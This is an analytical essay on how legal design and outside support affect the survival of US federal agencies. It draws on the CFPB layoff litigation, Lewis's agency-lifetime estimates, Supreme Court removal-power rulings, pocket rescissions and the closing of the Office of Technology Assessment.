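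On March 31, 2026, Vought adopted a new plan that would leave the bureau with 556 employees. Mondaq's *CFPB Workforce Restructuring Plan* reports that he declared all earlier plans "null and void" and said he intended to fulfil the bureau's statutory obligations efficiently. The CFPB (2026) asked the full D.C. Circuit to let it carry out the plan immediately, or to send the case back to Jackson with instructions to reconsider her injunction within 45 days.

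News reports gave different sizes for the same cut. Bloomberg Law's *Vought's Latest CFPB Plan Sent to Judge Who Halted Mass Firings* (2026) says Vought wanted to eliminate around half of the remaining staff, while Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans* (2026) puts the cut at about two-thirds. The reports differ because the bureau had already shrunk by the time Vought submitted the plan, from about 1,723 employees to 1,174 by Consumer Finance Monitor's count.

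| | Staff | Share of 1,723 | Share of 1,174 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier workforce | 1,723 | 100% | – |
| Left by the April 2025 notices | About 200 | 12% | – |
| Actual staff, March 2026 | 1,174 | 68% | 100% |
| Left by the March 2026 plan | 556 | 32% | 47% |

Under the plan, the bureau would lay off half of its remaining staff. It would then be two-thirds smaller than before Vought arrived, but that reduction includes 549 people who had already left.

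The new plan is much harder to call a shutdown than the old one. It would keep staff in supervision, enforcement, complaints, rulemaking and research, and the bureau says it based the numbers on its core statutory functions. But it would leave the bureau smaller than it was a few months after it opened in 2011. Less than six months earlier, Vought had been promising to close the bureau, which is a good reason for a judge to check his estimates of how many people each duty needs.

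The litigation probably accounts for much of the difference between 200 and 556. Vought needed a plan he could defend in court, and nothing in the evidence suggests he would have chosen 556 without that pressure.

On June 19, 2026, the full court refused to let the bureau start the layoffs. It returned the case to Jackson so that she could decide whether the new plan and other recent events justified changing the injunction. Those events included *Trump v. CASA* (2025), in which the Supreme Court limited judges' power to issue orders that protect people other than the plaintiffs. That rule is awkward to apply here because the bureau cannot easily keep a complaints service open for only a few named plaintiffs.

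The court set no deadline, and four judges would have settled the legal questions first, according to Orrick's *En banc D.C. Circuit denies CFPB motion to modify stay* (2026). The order left the injunction in force without ruling on whether Jackson had been right to grant it, although *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts* (Berry, 2026) describes the order as upholding the injunction.

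### Since June 2026

Jackson has not ruled on the plan, because both sides asked her to wait. Trump had nominated a permanent director, Brian Johnson, a Capital One executive who was the bureau's deputy director in Trump's first term. On July 10 Jackson paused the dispute over the layoffs so that Johnson could decide whether he wanted them, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB and NTEU Jointly Seek and Obtain Stay of Litigation* (2026). The injunction stays in force during the pause. If the Senate has not confirmed a director by January 3, 2027, the two sides must tell Jackson the next day whether the pause should continue.

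At his confirmation hearing, Johnson called the bureau "a creature of statute" and said he did not intend to eliminate it (Consumer Finance Monitor, *CFPB Director Nominee Brian Johnson Won't Endorse Eliminating the CFPB*, 2026). He also said he disagreed with none of Vought's decisions (Roland, *US CFPB nominee Johnson says he doesn't differ with any Vought decisions*, 2026). These answers are compatible if he means to keep a small bureau that does what the statute strictly requires.

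The Senate Banking Committee approved Trump's nominee to lead the CFPB on September 17, voting 13 to 11 along party lines (Reuters' *US Senate panel votes to advance Trump pick for consumer watchdog* (2026)). In early December, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still urging the full Senate to confirm him.

### What the protections preserved

The bureau's duties under the Dodd-Frank Act helped the plaintiffs' case most where they required a service that someone used. The Act requires the bureau to collect and respond to consumers' complaints, and the Virginia Poverty Law Center relies on that system to help its clients. The National Consumer Law Center uses the bureau's reports and data. Congress also created an ombudsman for private student loans, and one plaintiff, Ted Steege, was seeking the bureau's help to discharge the loans of his wife, who had died before she could get them cancelled.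 These plaintiffs could point to a loss of their own, which the nonprofit groups in the probationary cases had not done to the Supreme Court's satisfaction.

No comparable duty covers how many lawsuits the bureau brings or how often it examines lenders. In February 2025 the bureau dropped a case accusing Capital One of cheating savers out of about $2 billion in interest. In April its chief legal officer, Mark Paoletta, told staff to halve the number of examinations. Decisions like these fall within the discretion that Jackson said the plaintiffs were not challenging. A court can much more easily order an agency to keep its complaints line open than to supervise banks vigorously.

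The injunction preserved the jobs of most of the 1,483 people who received notices in April 2025, along with the data and contracts that a later director would need, but employees could still leave. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Gets Nod to Fire Most CFPB Workers as Court Lifts Hold* gives a count of roughly 1,700, which suggests that the figure of 1,723 dates from early 2025. If so, the bureau lost almost a third of its staff in about 13 months, nearly all of them while a court order forbade mass layoffs. That rate, about 29 percent a year, is roughly twice the 15 percent that GAO found across 11 agencies in 2025.

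Vought had told the D.C. Circuit that under the lower cap the bureau would run out of funds in the last quarter of 2026 unless it cut staff. In July the bureau's chief financial officer declared that, because of savings and the number of people who had left, it could keep its current staff indefinitely, provided that spending grew no faster than wages.

This removed the financial case for immediate layoffs. It also means the smaller bureau can now operate within the lower cap. According to the same declaration, the earlier payroll was unsustainable under the 6.5 percent cap, so a future director who wanted to rebuild the old workforce would probably need Congress to raise the cap.

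Vought's target may not require layoffs. If people kept leaving at the same rate and the bureau replaced none of them, it would fall from 1,174 employees to 556 in a little over two years, around the middle of 2028. The rate may slow, because the people most ready to leave have probably gone. But the bureau also plans to make staff return to the office after closing its regional offices, which would force many of them to move to Washington or resign. Consumer Finance Monitor compares this to a "backhand reduction in force". The agreement to pause the litigation does not cover the return-to-office plan.

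## Legal features meant to outlast a change of government

The CFPB's separate funding and its director's protection from dismissal were forms of insulation, legal features that limit a later president's or legislature's influence over an agency. The funding did not prevent the attempt to close the bureau, and the Supreme Court had already ended the director's protection by then. Even so, insulated American agencies have generally lasted longer than others, and some of the forms of insulation they relied on still have legal force.

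### Why legislators insulate agencies

In Moe's 1989 account, the coalition in power fears that its opponents will win an election and redirect an agency. Interest groups know this could happen, so they give politicians less credit for a gain that may not last. The coalition therefore writes protections into the law, even though they limit its own control while it is in office.

In the same year, McCubbins, Noll and Weingast explained insulation as a way to make promises believable. Suppose the House, the Senate and the president would all prefer a moderate new safety rule to none. The House may still refuse to pass it if the president could later tell the agency to enforce it far more strictly than they had agreed. The president can promise not to, but would have a strong incentive to break that promise once the bill became law. If the statute fixes the agency's procedures and limits the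 president's influence, the House no longer has to rely on the president's promise.

*The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis 2004) describes a weakness in both accounts. An election that brings an agency's opponents to power may also give them the votes to repeal its insulation. A law that gives commissioners seven-year terms protects them only until a new majority amends it. The difficulty of passing laws in the United States gives agencies some protection, but Lewis's earlier finding that hostile governments abolish agencies more often suggests that it is not enough.

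Lewis also argues that an agency the president cannot easily steer will tend to adopt policies close to what the middle member of Congress wants, so Congress has little reason to abolish it. The middle of Congress shifts much more slowly than the presidency, so an agency that stays close to the wishes of the Congress that created it will probably still be acceptable to later ones.

Insulation also has a drawback, because voters choose a president partly to change what the government does. As a senator in the 1930s, Harry Truman wanted an independent commission to regulate the nation's waterways, arguing that "Transportation should be no political football". As president, he complained that transport policy had become fragmented and unresponsive, and he came to support a single department that would answer to him.

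### How each feature works

Besides creation by statute, Lewis studied four protections.

Between 1945 and 1984, presidents usually had authority to submit reorganisation plans, which took effect unless Congress stopped them within a set period. Congress could not amend a plan, and party leaders struggled to organise opposition in time. To protect some agencies, Congress excluded them from these plans. It always excluded cabinet departments, and in some years it also excluded independent regulatory commissions. A president needed an ordinary law to abolish an excluded body.

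Most agencies must send their budget requests to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), a White House office that can change them before Congress sees them. OMB also checks what officials plan to tell Congress about money. Some agencies can bypass this review, for example by sending their request to Congress and OMB at the same time. The president can still propose a smaller budget, but Congress will know how much the agency asked for.

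Fixed terms usually give an agency's leaders three to seven years in office. If the president cannot dismiss them early, a new administration has to work with its predecessor's appointees until their terms end. The delay may be short, though. Lewis cites research by Susan Snyder and Barry Weingast, who found that presidents took about two years on average to gain control of the National Labor Relations Board through ordinary appointments.

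Party-balance rules limit how many members of a board can belong to one party. The president's party normally still has a majority, but members from the other party can see what the agency is doing and object publicly.

### Lewis's estimates

Lewis used almost the same list of agencies as in his 2002 study and recorded which features each one had. He then fitted an accelerated failure time model to the 416 agencies with complete data. In this type of model, each feature stretches or shrinks an agency's expected lifetime by a fixed proportion. If T is the lifetime in years,

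ln T = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + error

where each x is 1 if the agency has a given feature and 0 if it does not. A feature with coefficient b therefore multiplies the expected lifetime by e^b. Lewis estimated b₀ at 2.26, so an agency with none of the features or other characteristics in the model has a median lifetime of e^2.26, or about 9.6 years. The coefficient for creation by statute is 0.49. Since e^0.49 is about 1.6, a statute raises the median to about 15.6 years.

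| Characteristic | Coefficient | Standard error | Multiple of expected lifetime | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Created by statute | 0.49 | 0.18 | 1.6 | 1.1–2.3 |
| Excluded from reorganisation | 2.45 | 0.77 | About 12 | 2.6–52 |
| Bypasses budget review | 1.41 | 0.52 | 4.1 | 1.5–11 |
| Fixed terms | 0.43 | 0.33 | 1.5 | 0.8–2.9 |
| Party balance | 1.16 | 0.55 | 3.2 | 1.1–9.4 |
| Run by a board or commission | −0.69 | 0.22 | 0.5 | 0.3–0.8 |
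| Regulator | 0.94 | 0.31 | 2.6 | 1.4–4.7 |

The evidence for fixed terms is weak because the estimated range includes 1, which would mean no effect. Lewis finds the result significant only with a one-sided test, which is more lenient because it looks for an effect in just one direction.

The result for commissions is surprising because legislators often choose a commission to limit the president's control. But Lewis's model separates the commission form from the protections that usually come with it, and a commission whose members the president can dismiss is only slightly harder to control than an agency with a single head. Official reviews have also criticised commissions as slow and inefficient, which may make them easier targets.

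Multiplying the estimates for each feature gives a commission with fixed terms and party balance an expected lifetime about 2.5 times (0.5 × 1.5 × 3.2) that of an otherwise similar agency with a single head and neither protection. Without party balance, the figure falls to about 0.8. Party balance has the largest effect on these estimates, but the data can barely separate it from the effect of being a commission, because all but one of the 23 agencies with party balance were commissions.

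### How far to trust the estimates

The twelvefold figure for exclusion from reorganisation should not be taken literally. Only one agency in that group ended, the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, which Congress split into two departments. Lewis warns that so few endings could exaggerate the effect. The group also includes other cabinet departments, which politicians would seldom abolish anyway because they are large and prominent.

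The fourfold increase associated with bypassing budget review is weak evidence of how much longer an ordinary regulator would last if Congress gave it this right. Of the 37 such agencies Lewis names, 21 are government corporations, such as the passenger railway Amtrak, and nine belong to the legislative or judicial branch. Only seven are on the list because their own statutes let them bypass the review.

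The estimate for party balance is based on 23 agencies. When Lewis changed the model's other variables or left out temporary agencies, the multiple ranged from about 2 to 6.

A more general objection is that Congress may insulate agencies that would have lasted anyway, because a coalition strong enough to win fixed terms and party balance for an agency may also be strong enough to defend it later. Lewis tried to account for this by controlling for what each agency did and whether different parties controlled Congress and the presidency when it began. In other versions of the model, he controlled for the size of the majority and the year of creation. The insulated agencies still lasted longer.

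These controls only partly answer the objection. Lewis acknowledges that the ideal control would be how much support each agency had from the groups it served, but he had no measure of that. Such support probably explains some of the extra lifetime that he attributes to legal design.

Comparing agencies with similar origins can reduce this problem. Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, studied 63 organisations that the US government created during the Depression, in Franklin Roosevelt's first term. Sixteen still existed in 2007. Organisations created by law had lasted 37 years on average, compared with 23 for the rest. Those with a board or commission had lasted 34 years, compared with 24 for those without, the opposite of Lewis's result. However, these simple averages do not separate the commission form from the protections that often accompany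 it.

Boin and colleagues conclude that design matters but its effects change over an organisation's life, so the ability to adapt may matter just as much. They also found that 83 percent of the Roosevelt agencies that ended did so under a Democratic president and Congress. Some of these had been emergency measures, and protection from Republicans could not have saved agencies that Roosevelt's own party closed.

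These figures also count an agency as surviving even if it has stopped working. The MSPB is one of the seven agencies whose statutes let them bypass budget review, and its members have fixed terms and are balanced by party. Congress has never abolished it, but it lost its quorum in 2025 after Trump fired one of its members.

### The president's power to dismiss agency heads

That firing was possible because the Supreme Court had been narrowing the protection that fixed terms once gave. In *Myers* (1926), the Court held that the president could dismiss a postmaster without the Senate's consent. Nine years later, in *Humphrey's Executor*, it made an exception for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which regulates competition and consumer protection, reasoning that the agency's work was mainly "quasi-judicial and quasi-legislative" rather than executive. Congress later created many more commissions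 whose members the president could dismiss only for cause.

In *Seila Law* (2020), the Court refused to extend this exception to an agency with a single head, which ended the CFPB director's protection from dismissal. At first this helped the bureau's supporters, because the director Trump had appointed resigned at President Biden's request in January 2021, almost three years before her term was due to end. With the power to dismiss an agency's head, a friendly government can repair the agency as quickly as a hostile one can damage it, although lost staff take longer to replace.

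In 2025 the U.S. Supreme Court began letting Trump keep commissioners out of office while they challenged their removal. It did so in *Trump v. Wilcox* for members of the National Labor Relations Board and the MSPB. It said the Federal Reserve was different because it was a "uniquely structured, quasi-private entity", according to the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire independent agency heads*. In September the Court suspended an order that had kept Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the FTC, in her post (*Trump v. Slaughter*, 2025). It also agreed to decide her case without waiting for the appeals court.

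Trump dismissed Slaughter and another Democrat, Alvaro Bedoya, in March 2025. He accused neither of misconduct, but told them that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. On June 29, 2026, six U.S. Supreme Court justices held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that he was entitled to do this and overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who must be able to dismiss those who exercise it for him. Voters then know whom to blame when an agency misuses its power. The FTC exercises executive power because it writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them in court. Most regulators have at least one of these powers, so the ruling probably covers them too. The Court left open whether Congress could protect the heads of bodies without executive power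 from dismissal, and it contrasted the power to sue with powers that are only "investigative and informative".

Justice Sotomayor's dissent pointed out that Congress had been creating independent commissions since 1887. In her view, Congress had given them their powers on the understanding that experts from both parties would use them. Roberts answered that a long practice can still be unconstitutional. Congress had written nearly 300 legislative vetoes into law over 50 years before the Court rejected such vetoes in 1983. (The same 1983 decision led to the end of presidents' reorganisation authority.)

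Congress may be worse off than if the FTC had never been independent. In earlier cases the Court had struck down only the unconstitutional protection from removal and left the rest of the statute in force. An agency can therefore keep all the powers Congress gave it while losing the independence that made Congress willing to give them. Justice Gorsuch, who joined the majority, asked whether Congress would have delegated so much had it known that the president would control these agencies. The Congressional Research Service reports his view that Congress might now need a veto-proof majority to take those powers back.

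Moe, like McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, asked why a new majority would not repeal the legal protections that insulate an agency. The FTC's case is a different problem because its protection failed without a repeal. The president ignored it, and the Court agreed that it was invalid.

It is unclear how far down an agency the ruling reaches. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that its language was exceptionally broad and could give Trump direct control over virtually all federal employees. The Congressional Research Service says, more cautiously, that the ruling may affect civil service protections. If courts extend it that far, permanent staff could lose their notice and appeal rights.

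### The exception for the Federal Reserve

On the same day, the U.S. Supreme Court reached the opposite result for the central bank in *Trump v. Cook* (2026). Governors of the Federal Reserve serve 14-year terms, and the president may remove them only "for cause". In August 2025, Trump tried to dismiss Governor Lisa Cook over an allegation that she committed mortgage fraud before taking office. The Court voted five to four to let her stay in office while she contests the dismissal.

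The majority held that Trump had to tell Cook what the evidence was and give her a chance to respond before deciding whether to remove her. It did not fully define "cause", but said the threshold was substantial and depended partly on how serious the misconduct was and how closely it related to the governor's duties. Otherwise a president could use any past mistake as a pretext. The Court has not decided whether Trump may eventually remove Cook.

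It upheld the protection itself because of the Federal Reserve's history. The First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816, had similar responsibilities for the currency, and most of their directors answered to private shareholders. In the majority's view, this shows that the founders wanted to keep monetary policy free from political interference.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the Federal Reserve is the only exception so far to the rule in *Slaughter*, and courts may look for similar founding-era precedents when other agencies claim an exception. Few modern regulators could cite any. Justice Barrett, who had joined the majority in *Slaughter*, dissented in *Cook* partly because she saw a "serious tension" between the two decisions. Her criticism is hard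 to dismiss because the Federal Reserve also regulates banks, which looks much like the FTC's executive work.

The two early banks were well protected from presidential control, but they needed politicians to renew their charters, so opponents could end them by refusing. Congress let the First Bank's charter expire in 1811. In 1832 President Andrew Jackson, who could not control the Second Bank, vetoed a bill to extend its charter, and the bank came to an end.

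### Which features still bind

| Feature | Lewis's multiple | Legal position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Creation by statute | 1.6 | Only Congress can abolish the agency |
| Exclusion from reorganisation | About 12 | Adds nothing while presidents lack reorganisation authority |
| Bypass of budget review | 4.1 | Still in force, but the president can usually dismiss the officials who would use it |
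| Fixed terms | 1.5 | Probably no protection from dismissal at most regulators; still protect Federal Reserve governors |
| Party balance | 3.2 | Limits the president's party but does not force the president to appoint anyone else |

The agencies Lewis studied operated while *Humphrey's Executor* was still law, so his figures may overstate how much fixed terms and party balance would protect an agency created now. If insulated agencies lasted because their policies stayed close to the middle of Congress, as he argues, they may be less durable now that a president can replace their leaders.

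A fixed term still sets a date by which an official must leave or be reappointed, and for many posts the Senate must approve a new term. But a fixed term now does more to limit how long an ally of the president can stay than to protect an opponent.

Party-balance rules have a similar weakness. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, has five seats, and no more than three members may belong to the same party. The law firm Cooley explains in *Supreme Court Expands Presidential Authority Over Independent Federal Agencies* that this rule survives *Slaughter* but does not require the president to fill the other two seats. When Cooley wrote, the SEC had three Republicans and no Democrats.

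An evenly divided board is harder for one party to control. The Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law, is supposed to have three members from each party (The Washington Times, 2025). Most important decisions need four votes, so a president could not give allies enough votes to act alone.

The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could use this approach more widely, by requiring a quorum or a supermajority before a commission acts. *Slaughter* does not rule out such requirements, because they govern how an agency makes decisions rather than whom the president may dismiss. They would make it harder for a president to use a regulator against political opponents or to repeal its rules. But they cannot make a regulator do its job, and a quorum requirement lets a president stop it from acting by dismissing enough members.

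An official who is unlawfully dismissed may be able to stay in office while suing. In *Cook*, the Court confirmed that judges can order this for a Federal Reserve governor who is likely to win. The remedy is now of little use to most commissioners, because *Slaughter* makes them unlikely to win.

### Withholding money that Congress has appropriated

Insulation also depends on whether an agency receives the money Congress appropriates for it. Congress passed the Impoundment Control Act in 1974 after President Nixon repeatedly refused to spend appropriated funds. Under the Act, a president who wants to cancel spending must ask Congress and may withhold the money for 45 days while it considers the request. If Congress does not agree within that time, the president must release the money.

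This protection is weaker near the end of the fiscal year, because many appropriations expire on September 30. If the president asks Congress to cancel funding with fewer than 45 days left, the money can expire before the waiting period ends, even if Congress does nothing. GAO considers this tactic, called a pocket rescission, illegal because it lets the president cancel spending without a vote.

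In 2025 Trump used a pocket rescission to block $4.9 billion in foreign aid, the first use of one in nearly 50 years. Federal judge Amir Ali ordered the administration to commit $4 billion in foreign aid before the deadline. According to SCOTUSblog, he reasoned that officials might have discretion over how to spend the money, but not over whether to spend it.

On September 26, 2025, the Supreme Court suspended Ali's order. It said the government had sufficiently shown that the Impoundment Control Act prevents private groups from suing to enforce spending laws, according to JURIST's *US Supreme Court lets Trump freeze $4 billion in foreign aid* (2025). The Court also gave weight to the president's authority over foreign affairs and said it had not finally decided the case. Justice Kagan wrote in dissent that the practical effect was to let the executive stop committing $4 billion that Congress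 had appropriated, CBS News reports.

Public Citizen, an advocacy group that took the plaintiffs' side, called the order an invitation to continue withholding money illegally. The Court did not go that far, but the group's concern about enforcement is reasonable. The Act lets the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, sue for the release of funds, but if nobody else can sue, an agency's clients and contractors would have to rely on an official who may choose not to.

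The Court had been more willing to protect people who were already owed money. In March 2025, it voted five to four to leave in place an order to pay about $2 billion for foreign aid work that businesses and nonprofits had already completed. A regulator's contractors may therefore be able to get paid for finished work even if nobody can make the agency commission more.

Trump extended the method to domestic spending on September 25, 2026, when he asked Congress to cancel more than $800 million from 11 accounts, including money for immigrant services and diversity programmes. The fiscal year had five days left and the House was not due to return until after the November election, according to *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending* (Freking, 2026). GAO's general counsel concluded in *Impoundment Control Act of 1974* (2026), published on September 29, that the president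 could not withhold the money past its expiry. John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, said that many in his party agreed with some of the cuts but that he expected lawsuits over the process.

A case about these cuts would test how much the 2025 order depended on foreign affairs, because that part of the Court's reasoning would not apply to a domestic regulator, but the bar on private lawsuits would. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Administration Again Illegally Impounds Federal Funds* says that the courts and members of both parties agree with GAO that the administration's actions are illegal. Ali's ruling supports this, but the Supreme Court has not settled the question. *The Crisis of Appropriations Law* (2026) notes that appropriations law is often exempt from judicial review, so disputes like this one may never reach a full decision.

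A pocket rescission alone would rarely close a regulator. An agency that spends its budget evenly has only about an eighth left when 45 days of the fiscal year remain. The danger is greater if its leaders have delayed spending, because more money is left to expire. Money that Congress makes available for several years is safer, since the president must release it after 45 days if Congress has not agreed to cancel it.

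## Support from outside the agency

An agency has outside support when groups that would be harmed if the government cut it can act politically to prevent this. Lewis had no way to measure this support. It matters more now that presidents can replace the leaders of most regulatory agencies and private groups struggle to sue over withheld money, because an agency's defenders may have to turn to Congress instead of the courts.

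Anthony Downs claimed in 1967 that a bureau survives only while its services seem "worthwhile to some group with influence" over the resources it needs (quoted in Boin, Kofman and colleagues, 2016, *Does organizational adaptation really matter?*).

### How support protects an agency

An agency can be popular without having outside support. Most voters may approve of it and still do nothing when a government closes it, because few choose a candidate on that basis. A politician suffers politically for the cut only if someone notices the loss, belongs to an organisation that can respond, and has access to a person who can stop it.

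The Virginia Poverty Law Center relied on the CFPB's complaints system, so it noticed the agency's shutdown, and it was organised enough to join a lawsuit. 18F's client agencies also stood to lose something, but they answered to the president who was closing 18F.

Support also differs from capture, in which an agency makes its decisions to please the industry it regulates. A company can reasonably defend its regulator because it wants stable rules. The relationship becomes capture when the agency tries to keep the company's support by avoiding decisions the company would dislike. One useful test is whether a group would still defend the agency after losing a case to it.

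An agency that depends on one powerful group can be weak even if the group is large. In the late nineteenth century the Interior Department paid pensions to Civil War veterans and their families, so it had beneficiaries in every state and social class. Yet Carpenter (2001), in *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy*, describes it as perhaps the weakest agency in American government at the time. The department ran the pensions as congressional Republicans and the main veterans' organisation wanted.

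### Carpenter on reputation and varied allies

Carpenter, who later studied agency lifetimes with Lewis, wanted to explain why some agencies gain autonomy. He calls an agency autonomous when its officials do what they think best and politicians and interest groups let them, despite preferring something else.

Carpenter argues that an agency needs a reputation for doing something well that nobody else in government can do. If politicians can easily get the same service elsewhere, they have little reason to defer. The agency also needs ties to groups that differ in party, class and interests, so that no single party or lobby can speak for all its supporters. Publicity alone will not produce such a reputation, he argues, because it has to rest on real ability.

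His opening case is Gifford Pinchot, the chief forester in the Agriculture Department. Pinchot wanted to take over the national forests from the Interior Department and manage them more strictly. In 1903 Joe Cannon, who soon became Speaker of the House, attacked the plan and called Pinchot's bureau a "cheat and a fraud". Pinchot spent the next two years publicising the bureau's work and assembling allies with little else in common, including the General Federation of Women's Clubs, the Sierra Club, western ranchers' organisations and the National Board of Trade. Members of the House Public Lands Committee who had voted with Cannon changed sides, and in 1905 Congress approved the transfer.

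Pinchot then charged logging, mining and ranching businesses fees that the 1905 law had not provided for. His critics complained that Congress normally found out what people wanted and legislated accordingly, whereas Pinchot decided what he wanted and then persuaded the public to support it. The complaint was fair, since his bureau was mailing out more than 9 million circulars a year. An agency that can create its own public support may become hard for voters, as well as its enemies, to control.

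Carpenter's book is better evidence about autonomy than about survival, because he chose three departments that already existed a generation before 1900 and that nobody broke up or merged during the period he studied. Even the Interior Department, his example of failure, still exists, though it lost the forests. Outside support did not protect Pinchot himself, whom President Taft dismissed in 1910, but the Forest Service kept its land.

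Pinchot's success also may not be typical of agencies that seek new allies. Boin and colleagues followed 142 independent federal agencies between 1933 and 2011, of which 74 ended. Agencies that changed their stated missions before Congress required it were more likely to end than those that did not. Changing the mission may have increased the risk, or agencies already in trouble may have been more likely to seek a new purpose.

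### Patashnik on reforms that last

Carpenter's account depends heavily on talented officials. Patashnik (2008), in *Reforms at Risk*, instead examines why some highly praised reforms endure after they become law while others do not. Kelman (2008), in *How to sustain reforms*, explains that Patashnik concentrates on reforms that benefit the general public but have no powerful interest group to defend them.

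He argues that a reform lasts when it changes institutions and gives people reasons to invest in the new arrangement. Once companies have bought equipment or trained staff expecting a policy to continue, reversing it costs them money, so they will resist the reversal even if they opposed the policy at first.

Airline deregulation is an example of a reform that lasted. Until 1978 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly which routes and what they could charge. After Congress ended this system, airlines rebuilt their networks around hub airports and new low-cost carriers entered the market. Several older airlines that had done well under regulation went bankrupt. Within about ten years, a return to the old rules would have threatened the business of most surviving airlines, and the board no longer existed.

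The Tax Reform Act of 1986 lasted less well. Congress closed many special tax breaks and used the revenue to cut the top income tax rate from 50 to 28 percent. But the industries that lost their breaks kept their lobbyists, and the committees that wrote tax law could still grant new breaks. Few taxpayers had made investments that depended on a simpler tax code. Congress raised the top rate to 31 percent in 1990 and 39.6 percent in 1993, and added more breaks over the following years.

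The airline case is a poor model for protecting an agency, because the reform that lasted was the one that abolished it. The Civil Aeronautics Board had strong support from the airlines it shielded from competition, most of which opposed deregulation, but the regulated industry's support alone was not enough to stop Congress from closing it.

Beneficiaries can also become defenders of a programme if they plan their lives around it. According to Patashnik and Zelizer, President Johnson was confident that the older Americans insured by Medicare would mobilise to protect their new health benefits.

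### The Office of Technology Assessment

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had expert staff, a good reputation and a basis in law, but few people outside Congress depended on it for their lives or businesses. Congress created it in 1972 to study the likely effects of new technologies. Six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, governed it. By 1995 it was also past the age at which an agency's risk of abolition seems to peak.

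The Office of Technology Assessment was small, with a budget of about $22 million a year. Congress capped its permanent staff at 143, and contractors brought the total to around 200. Over its life it produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. A full assessment took 18 months on average and set out options without recommending one.

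In November 1994 Republicans won both chambers of Congress, taking the House for the first time in 40 years. Newt Gingrich, the new Speaker, wanted Congress to give up an agency of its own so that his party would have the moral authority to cut the executive branch more deeply. Graves and Schuman (2020), in *Science, Technology, and Democracy*, consider this symbolism by far the most important reason for closing the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Some Republicans also thought OTA's staff leaned left, and resented its criticism of President Reagan's missile defence plan.

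The official argument was that OTA duplicated other agencies' work. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for Congress's own budget, said the Congressional Research Service and GAO could do the same work, though he admitted that OTA had "done a good job". Other critics said its reports often arrived after Congress had made its decision. David Mason of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, told a hearing that OTA did "good work and useful work" but that Congress should abolish it. Politicians can ignore this kind of respect without political consequences.

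OTA had defenders in both parties. Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator who sat on its board, said that one OTA study had saved $368 million on computers for the Social Security Administration. He also said that OTA's warnings about the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, a federal body that subsidised substitutes for oil, had helped save $60 billion, though much of that saving was probably due to falling oil prices. Even if OTA had saved the whole sum, the benefit would have been about $225 per American, and nobody formed a lobby to protect the agency.

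In June 1995 the House considered moving the functions of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to the Congressional Research Service with a budget of $15 million. The proposal lost by 213 votes to 214, and Democrats accused the leadership of ignoring two members who were still trying to vote. House leaders agreed to cancel the result, and the next day the proposal passed by 220 to 204, according to the American Institute of Physics's *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote* (1995). The Librarian of Congress, whose library houses the Research Service, campaigned against the transfer, which might have cut into the library's own budget.

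In July the Senate rejected a similar rescue by 54 to 45, although the Republicans Orrin Hatch and Ted Stevens had sponsored it with four Democrats. AIP's *Senate Votes to Terminate OTA; Action Shifts to Conference Committee* (1995) warned that OTA could still disappear unless constituents told their representatives they wanted it. According to COSSA's *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995), the committee that reconciled the House and Senate bills agreed with Harry Reid, a Democratic senator, that OTA was "a luxury" and ended its funding. OTA closed on September 29.

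People who want to revive OTA disagree about how much Congress had valued it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) blames a lack of demand, because too few members ever used the office. Graves and Schuman report that it received many more requests than it could handle. Both can be right, because only committee chairs, the board and OTA's director could request a study. Democrats had held every House chair for 40 years, so OTA's main users there lost their positions in the same election that brought its opponents to power. The new chairs had little experience of using OTA and were cutting their own committees' staff by a third.

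Larger agencies were cut in the same round but survived. The General Accounting Office (GAO) lost nearly 900 of its 4,572 staff between 1994 and 1996, more than four times as many people as the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) employed. Closing OTA let Republicans say they had eliminated a whole agency, with much less political damage than closing GAO would have caused.

### Attempts to revive it

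OTA is unfunded but still exists in law, because Congress never repealed the act that created it. A new appropriation and new board appointments would be enough to reopen it, but no one has gotten the money through both chambers in 31 years. The Wilson Quarterly sensibly counts it among the agencies that ended in Lewis's data.

In 2004 the House voted 252 to 115 against an amendment to restore some of the Office of Technology Assessment's capacity, according to AIP's *Holt Amendment to Establish OTA-Capability* (2004). Another attempt failed on the House floor in 2018, according to Nextgov's *Congress Says It Doesn’t Need a Tech Advisory Office* (2018). The House approved $6 million for the office in 2019, but the final budget did not include it.

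By then GAO was doing some of the work through its own technology assessment team, which it planned to expand from 49 analysts to 140. The team was useful to Congress but weakened the case for OTA, because supporters could no longer say that nobody else provided the service.

Mark Takano and the Republican Jay Obernolte, joined by three Democrats, introduced the latest bill in October 2026. It would create a Congressional Office of Technology and address the old complaint about slowness by requiring the office to answer questions within two weeks. But the bill specifies no funding, according to *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026).

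### Support takes longer to build than staff

OTA grew quickly at first, from a reported staff of 42 in fiscal year 1974 to 151 in 1977. By then its founding director had resigned, the board's Republican vice chair had quit, and a *New York Times* columnist was accusing Senator Edward Kennedy of taking over the office. Congress had cut OTA's budget, and board members had their own aides working inside the office.

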